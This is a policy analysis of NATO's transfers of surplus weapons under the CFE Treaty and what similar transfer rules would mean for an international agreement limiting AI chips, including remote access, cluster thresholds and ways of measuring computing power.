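American officials openly welcomed the chance to transfer equipment instead of destroying it. General Galvin's written statement in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1991) lists as an extra benefit that "we will not be required to destroy this equipment". In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (1991), Paul Wolfowitz, a senior Pentagon official, described the transfers as a "program for military modernization" that would also ease America's obligations. In the same testimony,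 he said that changes in the Soviet Union had already "largely accomplished" NATO's original goal of reducing the threat of a surprise attack or large offensive. A critic could fairly ask why NATO was using a disarmament treaty to modernise its armies just as that threat was disappearing.

Both groups had the right to cascade, but only NATO could use it to keep more weapons, because every eastern state was over its ceilings for ground equipment. The Warsaw Pact had also dissolved by the summer of 1991, and its former members were sending Soviet troops home, so they were unlikely to accept Soviet tanks.

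NATO's members had also helped to make the right valuable to themselves. They agreed on their national ceilings shortly before signing the treaty, and their ministers endorsed the transfer plan less than three weeks after the signing. They probably had transfers in mind when they set Turkey's ceiling for armoured combat vehicles at more than twice the number it held.

Finally, NATO had much less to destroy than the other side, even before cascading reduced the amount further. Claiborne Pell, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, expected the Soviet Union and its former allies to destroy about 70,000 weapons under the treaty and its side agreements, and NATO at most about 6,000, not counting East German stock. The State Department told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the treaty would impose "minimal constraints on us, but major ones on Soviet successors".

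### Who made the charge?

Few people seem to have argued outright that cascading evaded the treaty's purpose. Wallner came closest, writing in the *OSCE Yearbook* for 1995/1996 that "disarming Europe by arming other regions" might be consistent with the treaty but was "at best a morally questionable undertaking".

Wallner makes this judgement just after discussing Germany's gifts and sales to NATO allies, but it also covers exports by central and east European states. The words "other regions" suggest he was thinking mainly of sales outside Europe, since a tank that went from Germany to Denmark stayed in the area the treaty covered. He wanted new rules on arms transfers and did not accuse the donors of breaking the existing ones. Later in the article he gives examples of conduct he considered "obviously inconsistent with the Treaty", and cascading is not among them.

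Other critics had different concerns. BASIC and Human Rights Watch objected mainly to what the weapons might do in Greece and Turkey. *Strengths and Weaknesses of the CFE Treaty* (Dean, 1991) lists many shortcomings, including that NATO was in practice reducing little more than East German equipment, but it does not mention the transfers. Dean had led the American delegation at the earlier Vienna talks. Senator Jesse Helms's serious doubts about the treaty concerned thousands of weapons he believed the Soviet Union had failed to declare.

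Moscow had the most obvious reason to complain about cascading. *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Wilcox, 2020) uses Soviet and Russian documents to study Moscow's attitude to the treaty. When western governments protested in late 1990 that Soviet weapons were leaving for Asia, the Soviet General Staff pointed to American weapons leaving for the Persian Gulf. After the treaty took effect, Russia raised four main problems, none of them cascading: the flank limits, the destruction of weapons, the status of the Baltic states and NATO's enlargement. Moscow may have seen little point in attacking a rule it had signed, especially when many more of its own weapons had escaped destruction beyond the Urals.

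### The case for the transfers

Evasion usually means using a rule in a way that its drafters did not intend. The negotiators wrote paragraph 8 so that allies could pass weapons on, and all 22 states signed it. Donors and recipients had to notify the other parties when their liabilities changed, and foreign inspectors could watch contractors cut up the old tanks. NATO stayed within its group limits. Its members were open about what they hoped to gain, and the Senate committee predicted that the transfers would "modernize and strengthen NATO".

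Galvin's main argument was about waste. He told senators that it made no sense to destroy an M60A3 while another ally kept an old M-47.

The Soviet Union could avoid this kind of waste without a special rule, because its army could move newer tanks from one regiment to another and scrap the older ones they replaced. NATO's tanks belonged to many governments, so the same exchange required a change of owner. Without paragraph 8, the treaty would have been harder on an alliance of many armies than on one large army.

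This is a good answer to the complaint that cascading was one-sided, but only where recipients scrapped an old weapon for each new one. It does not justify the armoured combat vehicles that recipients added to their forces using spare room under their treaty limits, because the Soviet Union had no spare room under its own.

The eastern group started with more weapons, so equal limits required it to make larger cuts. NATO's smaller share of the destruction is therefore not evidence of evasion either. Pell cited the difference as a sign of the treaty's success.

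### Did the treaty allow limits to be met "only" by reduction?

The best legal argument against cascading comes from the first paragraph of Article VIII. In the text published on the defence website GlobalSecurity.org, the numerical limits "shall be achieved only by means of reduction" under the treaty's procedures. Giving a tank to Turkey was not one of those procedures, so arguably a donor could not meet its limit by giving tanks away.

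However, paragraph 1 applies only to the limits in Articles IV, V and VI, which cover each group, the zones, and the largest share that any single state could hold. It does not mention Article VII, which sets the national ceilings. A donor that gave away tanks was getting down to its national ceiling. Transfers did not change the group's total, so NATO could not use them to get down to its group limit and still had to make reductions.

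NATO's members held about 34,200 armoured combat vehicles in November 1990, and the group limit was 30,000. They had to eliminate more than 4,200 vehicles, no matter how they shared them out among themselves.

Paragraph 8 therefore affected how many weapons a state had to reduce, and paragraph 1 governed how. The State Department's analysis for the Senate, part of which is online as *Article VI*, explains "only" in much the same way, as emphasising that the listed procedures were the sole means of reducing a weapon. A state that wanted to use another method during the reduction period needed approval from the Joint Consultative Group, the committee in which the parties dealt with questions about the treaty.

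The zones create a small difficulty for this reading, because transferring a tank from Germany to Spain lowered the innermost zone's total without anyone reducing the tank. But an army that moved its own tanks from Germany to a base further out would also lower that total, and Article IV let members of a group place their weapons in any zone up to that zone's limit. If "only" prohibited the transfer, it would also prohibit ordinary troop movements.

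Paragraph 7 settles the matter, because its exception for paragraph 8 would be pointless if paragraph 1 had already ruled out transfers.

### Did Europe end up with fewer weapons?

The treaty's preamble calls for a balance in Europe "at lower levels than heretofore". Cascading did little harm by this standard. In November 1995, NATO had 57,194 weapons in the treaty's five categories, well below its limit of 78,800. If it had also destroyed the 950 weapons that cascading saved from destruction, its total would have been less than 2 percent lower.

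States' voluntary cuts to their forces mattered far more. The Arms Control Association counts more than 17,955 voluntary reductions or conversions below the treaty's limits between 1992 and 2008. In January 2007, the 22 NATO members then in the treaty held 61,281 weapons, about 60 percent of what it allowed them.

People who thought Europe still had too many weapons had more reason to blame the treaty's limits than cascading. Dean pointed out that the limits left NATO with four times, and the Soviet Union with three times, the arms that the German army had at the start of the Second World War.

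The result looks worse when countries are considered individually. Greece and Turkey finished the reduction period with more treaty-limited weapons than they had at its start, largely because they were given armoured combat vehicles. The treaty did not require every country to disarm, but a reader of its preamble alone would not have expected it to help two countries add weapons.

The preamble also calls for an end to disparities that threatened stability. In December 1990, according to Wilcox, a report to Mikhail Gorbachev warned that the collapse of the Warsaw Pact would leave NATO with an advantage of 1.4 to 1 over the Soviet Union under the treaty. This is almost exactly the ratio of their ceilings, 75,912 weapons for NATO's members and 52,975 for the Soviet Union. Cascading helped some NATO allies fill their ceilings and improved the weapons they held, but it did not create this imbalance,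 which arose because the Soviet Union had negotiated as the leader of an alliance and then lost its allies.

### Did cascading make a surprise attack easier?

Both alliances had most feared a surprise attack through Germany. The transfers moved tanks away from there, to the flanks and to countries such as Spain and Portugal. If anything, this made a sudden NATO attack in central Europe a little harder.

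Turkey is a harder case, because it bordered the Soviet Union in the Caucasus and received much better tanks. But the flank limit stopped NATO from increasing its total number of tanks in the region. A large offensive also needs much more than tanks. Dean listed vehicles for carrying fuel and ammunition, mobile air defences, field hospitals and portable bridges. The treaty did not limit this equipment, an omission Dean considered serious, and the American law on the transfers did not cover it.

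The preamble aims to eliminate the capability for surprise attack and for "large-scale offensive action in Europe". It names no attacker, so this could describe a war between Greece and Turkey as well as one between NATO and the Soviet Union. Cascading probably worked against this aim in the case of Greece and Turkey, since it gave both armies better tanks, although it left the ratio between them unchanged. The treaty offered little protection against such a war, because its main limits were designed to balance one alliance against the other.

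### Good faith and the weapons beyond the Urals

A state can obey every rule in a treaty and still act in bad faith, for example by misleading the other parties about its plans. There is little sign that NATO did this, though the Soviet Union's conduct was more doubtful.

Between January 1989 and November 1990, the Soviet Union moved about 57,300 weapons beyond the Urals, where the treaty would not limit them. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet Union explained what had happened to them and promised to eliminate 14,500 weapons by the end of 1995. The last row of the table shows what Russia admitted in January 1996, according to Wilcox.

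| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved beyond the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | 57,300 |
| *Given to units in the east* | 8,000 | 11,200 | 1,600 | 20,800 |
| *Put into storage* | 8,400 | 4,700 | 16,400 | 29,500 |
| *Used for replacement and repair* | 0 | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Promised for elimination | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 14,500 |
| Eliminated by January 1996 | 1,264 | 685 | 3,453 | 5,402 |

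General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told Galvin that the army had not yet decided what equipment it would need after its reorganisation. It would keep the best weapons, exchange some of them for older ones in eastern units, and use others for spare parts. Galvin told the senators that NATO would call this cascading.

The comparison is a good one because the Soviet promise did not require the 14,500 weapons to be among those that had crossed the Urals. The army could keep newer tanks from Europe and scrap old ones that had always been in Asia, much as Greece scrapped M-47s to make room for M60s.

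But a tank given to Greece, unlike one in Siberia, still counted towards a limit and remained open to inspection. The Soviet Union also offered much less destruction in return. For every four weapons that NATO's donors no longer had to destroy, recipients had to destroy about three more. The Soviet Union promised to eliminate about one weapon for every four it moved, and by January 1996 Russia had eliminated fewer than one in ten.

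The removals broke no rule. International law generally requires a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect, but the Soviet Union moved these weapons before it signed. Galvin acknowledged that nothing had prohibited the removals, but said there was a question whether they were "truly in the spirit of the negotiations". Dean called the removals the treaty's worst problem and blamed NATO for not foreseeing it. Dean thought NATO should have asked for a ban or a strict limit on removals in the spring of 1989, as soon as the two sides had agreed which types of weapon to reduce.

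The Soviet government had innocent reasons for moving some of the equipment. It was withdrawing from eastern Europe and cutting its army, and it said it lacked the facilities to house everything west of the Urals. But the December 1990 report to Gorbachev also called a reserve of weapons beyond the Urals "extremely necessary" to make up for NATO's advantage. Wilcox found that within two months, most of the officials who had signed that report approved instructions for the foreign minister to tell the Americans that the Soviet Union did not intend to create a strategic reserve there. The June 1991 statement made the same promise publicly. This is much better evidence of bad faith than anything known about NATO's transfers.

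Russia blamed a lack of money and facilities for its failure to eliminate the 14,500 weapons on time. According to Wallner, the parties agreed in May 1996 to give it until 2000 and, under certain conditions, to let it leave weapons outdoors with their hoods open until they decayed.

### Exports from Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Belarus

Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria together planned to export about 6,900 weapons, more than the 4,206 that NATO cascaded. Belgium was the only NATO member that had reported plans to export treaty-limited equipment, and those plans covered just 38 aircraft, according to the Senate committee's report, which is hosted on the Federation of American Scientists website.

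The treaty did little to stop states from abusing its exemption for weapons awaiting export. A state had to explain an unusually high number of these weapons only if it reported such a number in more than two consecutive annual information exchanges and another party asked about it. Wallner's examples of dubious conduct included using this exemption to lower reduction liabilities.

Exports served one of the treaty's aims better than some of NATO's transfers did. Selling a T-72 to Syria left one fewer tank in Europe, but giving an armoured vehicle to Turkey did not reduce Europe's total unless Turkey scrapped another. The treaty's aims concerned only Europe, so they give no grounds for objecting to the sale to Syria. Wallner's moral objection fits such sales best, because they reduced the number of weapons in Europe by increasing it elsewhere.

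Belarus wanted to do something similar in 1995. It stopped destroying weapons that February, saying it could not afford to continue and would rather sell its surplus tanks. It also hoped for western money.

By then it was probably too late for exports to help. Under paragraph 8, Belarus could have passed tanks to another former Soviet republic that had room under its limit, as NATO's members had done among themselves. But selling them to a country outside the group would not have reduced the number it had to destroy.

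NATO's members protested, but this had no effect. Belarus resumed destruction only in October, after Germany's foreign minister had assured it of support and the first technical help had arrived. Belarus missed the deadline the following month.

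## Would moving AI accelerators to permitted holders raise the same problems?

Most of the problems with cascading would recur under an agreement that limited how many AI accelerators (chips built for training and running AI models) each state could hold but let owners transfer surplus chips to other permitted holders. Replacing old equipment with new would matter more than it did with tanks, because chips improve much faster. Unlike a tank donor, a chip donor could also keep using the chips it had given away, over the internet.

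No treaty limits AI chips today. The closest thing to national ceilings was the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation of January 2025 that would have capped most countries' imports of advanced chips at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s each. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

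### What has been proposed?

Writers on AI agreements usually compare chips with nuclear material. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would let states that followed the rules accumulate large amounts of computing power.

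The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagine a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. The draft covers any set of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It has three main rules for these clusters:

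- Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party must find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. It must also give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips, updated at least every 90 days.
- A party must give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body has to approve the move, and inspectors may watch it.
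- Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision or resell the parts without permission.

The draft's rules limit what people do with AI chips, but none limits how many a party may hold. They ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of 2025, and require approval for training with more than 10²² operations. The United States and China could together cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, but the cap is meant to leave room for replacements and modest growth.

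A party to this agreement would therefore have no surplus to give away. The draft's withdrawal rule comes closest to cascading. A state that leaves must either hand its covered clusters over to control approved by the United States and China or make them permanently unusable.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips. If nobody had any, a state that wanted to break the agreement would first have to build a chip industry, which could take a decade or more. They decided against it because they thought inspectors could monitor how people use chips and because chips have many safe uses. But they concede that they may not have struck the best balance. Negotiators who trusted monitoring less might well want numerical limits.

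The draft cites many arms control treaties as precedents, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the START treaties on nuclear weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It does not mention the CFE Treaty, and this report's comparison with cascading does not come from any of these proposals.

### Swapping A100s for H100s

Suppose an agreement allows two allies 10,000 AI chips each, whatever the model. One has 20,000 H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and the other has 10,000 A100s, the previous model, from 2020. The first can destroy its 10,000 surplus H100s or give them to the second, which would then have to scrap all its A100s.

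Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second and the H100 at 989 trillion in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. By this measure, an A100 equals about 0.32 of an H100.

| | At the start | Donor destroys its surplus | Donor gives its surplus to the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's chips | 20,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| Ally's chips | 10,000 A100s | 10,000 A100s | 10,000 H100s |
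| **Total chips** | **30,000** | **20,000** | **20,000** |
| Ally's computing power, in H100-equivalents | 3,155 | 3,155 | 10,000 |
| **Total computing power, in H100-equivalents** | **23,155** | **13,155** | **20,000** |

Destruction and transfer both cut the number of chips by a third, but destruction cuts the allies' combined computing power by 43 percent, while transfer cuts it by only 14 percent. After a transfer, the receiving ally has about 3.2 times its former peak computing power but reports no change in its number of chips.

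The actual gain would depend on what the chips are used for. The H100 can also use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles its speed, and the A100 has no equivalent for training. Where 8-bit training works well, the H100 is more than six times as fast. The speed of text generation often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H100 reads memory only about 1.6 times as fast as the larger-memory version of the A100.

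The same weakness let Greece replace M-47s with M60A3s under an unchanged ceiling, but tank designers took about 25 years to get from the M-47 to the M60A3, while Nvidia got from the A100 to the H100 in two.

Chips are much easier to compare than tanks. Nobody could say exactly how many M-47s an M60A3 was worth, so the CFE negotiators would have struggled to account for quality in the limits even if they had wanted to. Chipmakers publish their chips' speeds, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, lists several measures that an agreement could use. An agreement that counted computing power would avoid the problem in the table, or at least reduce it.

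### Would recipients fill unused allowances?

If the ally's limit were 15,000 chips, it could accept the 10,000 H100s and scrap only 5,000 A100s. The two allies would then have 25,000 chips between them, 5,000 more than if the donor had destroyed its surplus. Greece and Turkey did the same thing with armoured combat vehicles, and this accounts for most of the roughly 950 weapons that cascading saved from destruction.

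States would probably ask for accelerator limits well above what they held, since most want more computing power every year. Even when NATO's armies were shrinking in 1990, its members gave Turkey a ceiling for armoured vehicles of more than twice Turkey's holdings.

If states filled these allowances, transfers would less clearly be the cause. Turkey had room for another 1,618 armoured vehicles in 1990 and had not bought them, partly because it could not easily afford to. A country with room for 5,000 more AI chips might just order new ones. A transfer would then change where the chips came from but not how many the country ended up with.

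Transfers would matter more for poorer states, and for all states if an agreement capped production, which the draft allows. With few new chips for sale, states could end up filling their allowances mainly with second-hand ones.

### Which countries would gain most?

Only NATO could use cascading to keep more weapons. A similar rule for chips, limited to transfers within an alliance, would probably favour the United States. It has more AI chips than any other country, and many allies with data centres and the money to run them. China has fewer close allies, and its advanced chip industry is still developing.

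American law already contains a rule of this kind. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will end up with someone else. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. If an American company and a Malaysian one both had data centres in Johor, an exporter would need a licence to supply the Malaysian company but could supply the American one by filing the reports.

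The draft agreement has no blocs. It presumes that the technical body will approve chip sales between any two parties. But the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, so China could block a shipment of American chips to Japan, whereas the Soviet Union could not block American tanks bound for Greece. The veto would prevent one side from gaining too much, but it could also stop nearly all transfers when relations were bad.

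A ban on transfers would also treat countries unequally. American companies could sell older chips to one another and scrap the oldest within the United States, without changing the national total, and Chinese companies could do the same in China. They would not need a special rule, just as the Soviet army did not need one to move tanks between regiments, but a small country with a few thousand ageing chips would need one.

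### What might the recipients do with the chips?

Human Rights Watch found that Turkey had used tanks and armoured carriers against Kurdish towns and villages, and that they were the same models its allies had supplied. A government could likewise use donated chips to watch its own citizens or to plan cyberattacks. The uses that worry BIS include cyber-espionage, disinformation and building better weapons.

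Monitoring under the draft agreement would be much closer than under the CFE Treaty. CFE inspectors counted weapons and watched contractors destroy old ones, but did not track the remaining weapons in service. The draft provides for continuous checks on how covered clusters are used, with cameras and resident inspectors if necessary. But these checks are meant to catch prohibited training, and a police force that used an existing model to recognise faces in a crowd would not be breaking the agreement.

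Checking for harmful uses as well would be hard. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. The draft also allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, where some of the most worrying uses would probably take place.

Harm would also be harder to link to donated chips than to donated tanks. Witnesses in Şırnak could at least describe the tanks that drove into their town, but the victim of a cyberattack cannot see which chips the attacker used. The same software could run equally well on chips the attacker already owned.

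Some governments already attach conditions to chip sales. Until January 2026, the United States presumed that it would refuse applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China. Since then, it has considered them case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists some of the conditions, including testing in the United States, checks on customers and safeguards on remote access. These conditions, like Germany's on the armoured carriers it gave Turkey, will be weak unless the supplier can see what happens after delivery.

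### Could chips move outside the limits?

The CFE Treaty did not apply in south-eastern Turkey or east of the Urals. An agreement on chips would have other gaps, even if it covered all of its members' territory.

The most obvious gap would be countries that had not joined. The draft presumes that parties will not sell them chips, but a halt in sales would not bring back chips that had left before the agreement took effect. The draft has no equivalent of the CFE Treaty's rule on holdings at signature, which dealt with equipment moved out after signing but before the treaty took effect. It urges governments to start tracking chips early, and allows its parties to use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including states that never joined.

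Small clusters are another gap, because an owner could divide 10,000 H100s into 625 sets of 16, each just small enough to escape monitoring. The draft forbids splitting up clusters for this purpose, but enforcing the ban would require finding them. Large data centres show up on satellite images and in electricity records, but Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Their timetable has authorities still looking for the smallest covered clusters in the second year, although the draft requires parties to declare all of them within 120 days.

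Chips are easier to hide than tanks because they are much smaller. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. The 10,000 chips in the example would fill 1,250 of these servers, which together weigh about as much as three M60 tanks. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Because chips are so easy to hide, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says the main purpose of physical inspections should be to ensure that declared chips do not leave their data centres.

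### Giving away the chip and keeping its use

When the United States gave Greece an M60 tank, the American army could no longer use it. AI chips are different because most people use them remotely. A company in California can train a model in a data centre in Norway about as easily as in one nearby.

The donor in the earlier example could therefore send its 10,000 surplus H100s to its ally and rent them back the same day. It would hold 10,000 chips, its limit, but could still use 20,000. The ally would have scrapped its A100s and gained little except rent. An inspector who counted chips in both countries would find no violation.

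The United States took several years to deal with this problem in its export controls. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies that providing computing power over the internet did not count as exporting the computer. A data centre abroad could therefore legally rent chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

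American officials first controlled where chips went, and since November 2023 they have also considered who owns the recipient. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this license requirement, which covers subsidiaries of companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever the subsidiaries are. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else owned.

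Under the regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in those countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

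The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days to keep them. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt because officials do not think they pose the same threat.

"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s would reach that threshold. The American threshold is fairly generous, because under the draft agreement's efficiency assumptions, 760 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for training, in a little over two weeks.

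A company may also be able to stay below the threshold by using several suppliers. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several that are linked and work as one. On that reading, a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence, although it would be hard to train one model across all ten.

A limit on use, like the draft's, largely avoids the problem of remote access, whereas a limit on the number of chips in each country does not. The draft prohibits training with more than 10²⁴ operations in a monitored data centre, regardless of who owns the chips or where the customer is. Under the draft, owners of small clusters are expected to send their chips to larger facilities and keep using them remotely. Companies in countries outside the agreement can also rent monitored chips, though Scher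 and colleagues suggest that parties could ban this if necessary.

### How chips age

Tanks last for decades, but the lifetime of an AI chip is "typically only a few years", according to Scher and colleagues. NATO took three years to carry out its transfer plan, but within about two years of the first H100s, Nvidia was shipping a successor that was more than twice as fast.

In one way this makes transfers less worrying. A state that received 10,000 chips and then left the agreement would have an advantage for a few years, whereas Turkey was still using its American M60s more than 20 years after it got them. Scher and colleagues similarly argue for treating chips more leniently than chipmaking machines, because the machines could supply a country with new chips for many years after it withdrew.

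But ageing also reduces the value of what the recipient gives up. Greece would probably have kept many of its M-47s for years if the treaty had let it. An ally with 10,000 A100s might already plan to scrap them because they use a lot of electricity for the work they do. If scrapping them entitles it to H100s, it gives up almost nothing in exchange.

The draft would slow this ageing because it bans research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them. Chips would still break, but newer ones would no longer make them obsolete. Better training methods could even make an old chip more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling to a third of its previous level each year. They want to restrict research into these methods too, but any progress that continued would let a transferred chip do more.

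Money would also matter more than it did with tanks. The American army had no further use for its M60s and gave them away. At 2025 prices, 10,000 new H100s cost more than $300 million. Most owners are companies, which would want to sell their surplus quickly, before the price fell, so chip owners would probably lobby hard for the right to transfer them. Recipients would have to pay for buildings and power as well as the chips. Ten thousand H100s use about 7 megawatts before cooling, compared with 4 for the same number of A100s.

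### Many chips working together

A developer can connect thousands of chips to train one model, so it matters how many chips end up in the same place. The draft includes estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach its training limit.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to carry out 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
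| 100 | 4 months |
| 16 | 2 years |

If a donor sends 10,000 H100s to an ally that already has a large cluster, the ally can train bigger models than before. If it sends 1,000 each to ten allies, none of them can match the donor, but each could exceed the draft's training limit in less than two weeks. Spreading chips out therefore makes the largest projects harder but lets more countries carry out smaller ones. Whether concentrating or spreading the chips is worse depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows.

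Better networks and software may make it less important where chips are located. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which splits the work between sites, to let many data centres "effectively act as one". They warn that somebody trying to evade an agreement might combine several groups of, say, 5,000 chips. Ten allies with 1,000 chips each could then combine them for one large project again.

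The tank transfers had no close parallel to this because, although NATO's armies could fight together, a thousand tanks in Greece and a thousand in Norway could not quickly be combined into a single force.

### The case for passing chips on

General Galvin's argument about waste applies equally to destroying H100s while an ally runs A100s. An H100 does about three times the work of an A100 for less than twice the electricity, so scrapping the A100s instead would waste less. Hospitals, universities and companies could use the H100s for work the draft agreement is meant to protect, such as medical research.

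This argument is strongest if the agreement is meant to limit the number of chips to make monitoring easier. It is much weaker if the agreement is meant to reduce computing power, because losing the H100s would then serve that purpose.

Transfers could also spread access to AI more widely, since a few companies and countries now own most of the world's advanced chips. But donors could instead give an ally remote access to chips that stay where they are. This would be cheaper for the ally, which would not need a data centre, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. However, the host could cut the ally off in a dispute. Governments that worry about this would want chips on their own soil, much as Turkey had good reason to want tanks of its own after living through an American arms embargo.

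The best argument for transfers may be that they would give states a reason to join. Under a limit on AI chips, most countries would give up something they do not yet have in return for safety from projects that are mainly American or Chinese. The draft allows only parties to own covered clusters. Scher and colleagues describe the right to make and keep chips without interference from other states as a positive incentive to take part. A supply of good second-hand chips would make joining more attractive, especially to countries that could not afford new ones.

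The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons keep access to civilian nuclear technology. It has 191 parties, but North Korea left and built nuclear weapons, and the draft acknowledges that sanctions did not stop it. The draft's proposed agreement would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its clusters, but a government that had decided to break with the coalition might refuse.

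## What transfer rules could prevent those problems?

Drafters could prevent most of the problems by setting limits in computing power and requiring each recipient to scrap as much computing power as it receives. They would need another rule for chips that a state uses over the internet. Every option depends on inspectors knowing which chips exist and where they are, and only some of the tools for that are ready. Strict rules would also shut out countries with no old chips to scrap, unless drafters made an exception.

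### Measuring computing power

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains a suitable unit, the H100-equivalent. It converts other chips into this unit by their total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The American rule on remote access uses the same measure. An H100 scores 15,824 and an A100 scores 4,992, so an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. A state with a ceiling of 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore hold 10,000 H100s or about 31,700 A100s. At its ceiling, it could not swap old chips for the same number of faster ones.

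Manufacturers could design chips to get around the measure, as Nvidia did with the H20, which it made for China under American export limits. The H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's processing performance but reads its memory about a fifth faster, which suits it to running trained models. A state could hold more than six H20s for every H100 it gave up.

The draft deals with part of this problem by also counting memory. A cluster needs monitoring if either its computing power or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. An H20 counts as 1.2 H100s by memory. National ceilings could likewise use whichever figure is higher.

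A fixed ceiling on chips would also let states train more capable models as training methods improved. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the training limits immediately, for 30 days, if delay would be dangerous. Ceilings on holdings would be harder to lower quickly, because states would have to switch off or scrap chips they had paid for.

### Scrapping as much as arrives

If a recipient had to scrap as much computing power as it received, the two states together would end up with no more than if the donor had destroyed its surplus. But the rule would waste working chips. The ally in the earlier example has 10,000 A100s, equivalent to 3,155 H100s, so it could accept only 3,155 of the donor's 10,000 surplus H100s. The donor would have to destroy the other 6,845.

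A recipient might try to meet its scrapping requirement with broken chips. The draft counts broken chips as working ones, which stops owners from hiding good chips by calling them broken. Combined with equal scrapping, though, this rule would let a state exchange about three broken A100s for a working H100.

Few chips die in normal use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of an American supercomputing centre that physically replaced about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s a year. At that rate, the ally would have about 45 dead chips a year, but it could import more dead ones. Inspectors should therefore give credit only for chips that work when switched on and that the recipient already held when the agreement began. The CFE Treaty had a similar rule about where weapons were when it was signed.

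Even an honest exchange could favour the recipient. The measure doesn't count the extra speed that some chips gain from using shorter numbers, as the H100 does in 8-bit training. An ally that swapped 10,000 A100s for 3,155 H100s would roughly double its computing power for 8-bit training.

### Cancelling unused headroom

A rule on transfers does not stop a state that is below its ceiling from buying new chips. Drafters could prevent this by lowering each state's ceiling to what it held on a certain date. A state that received chips would then have to scrap an equal amount of computing power, even without a separate rule on transfers.

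States could respond by buying as many chips as possible before the date. Drafters could choose a past date, but they would need reliable records from that time. American export records show how many chips a customer has received, which may differ from how many it still has.

### One donor and one recipient

The table applies these rules to the same two states. The donor starts with 20,000 H100s and the ally with 10,000 A100s. Where limits are measured in computing power, the donor's ceiling is 10,000 H100-equivalents and the ally's is 5,000. Each row assumes that the donor transfers as many chips as the rule allows and destroys the rest of its surplus.

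| Rule | H100s transferred | H100s destroyed | Combined computing power left, in H100-equivalents | If the ally later buys chips up to its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10,000 chips each | 10,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 or more |
| Limits in computing power | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| The same, with equal scrapping | 3,155 | 6,845 | 13,155 | 15,000 |
| The same, with unused headroom cancelled | 3,155 | 6,845 | 13,155 | 13,155 |
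| Limits in computing power, no transfers | 0 | 10,000 | 13,155 | 15,000 |

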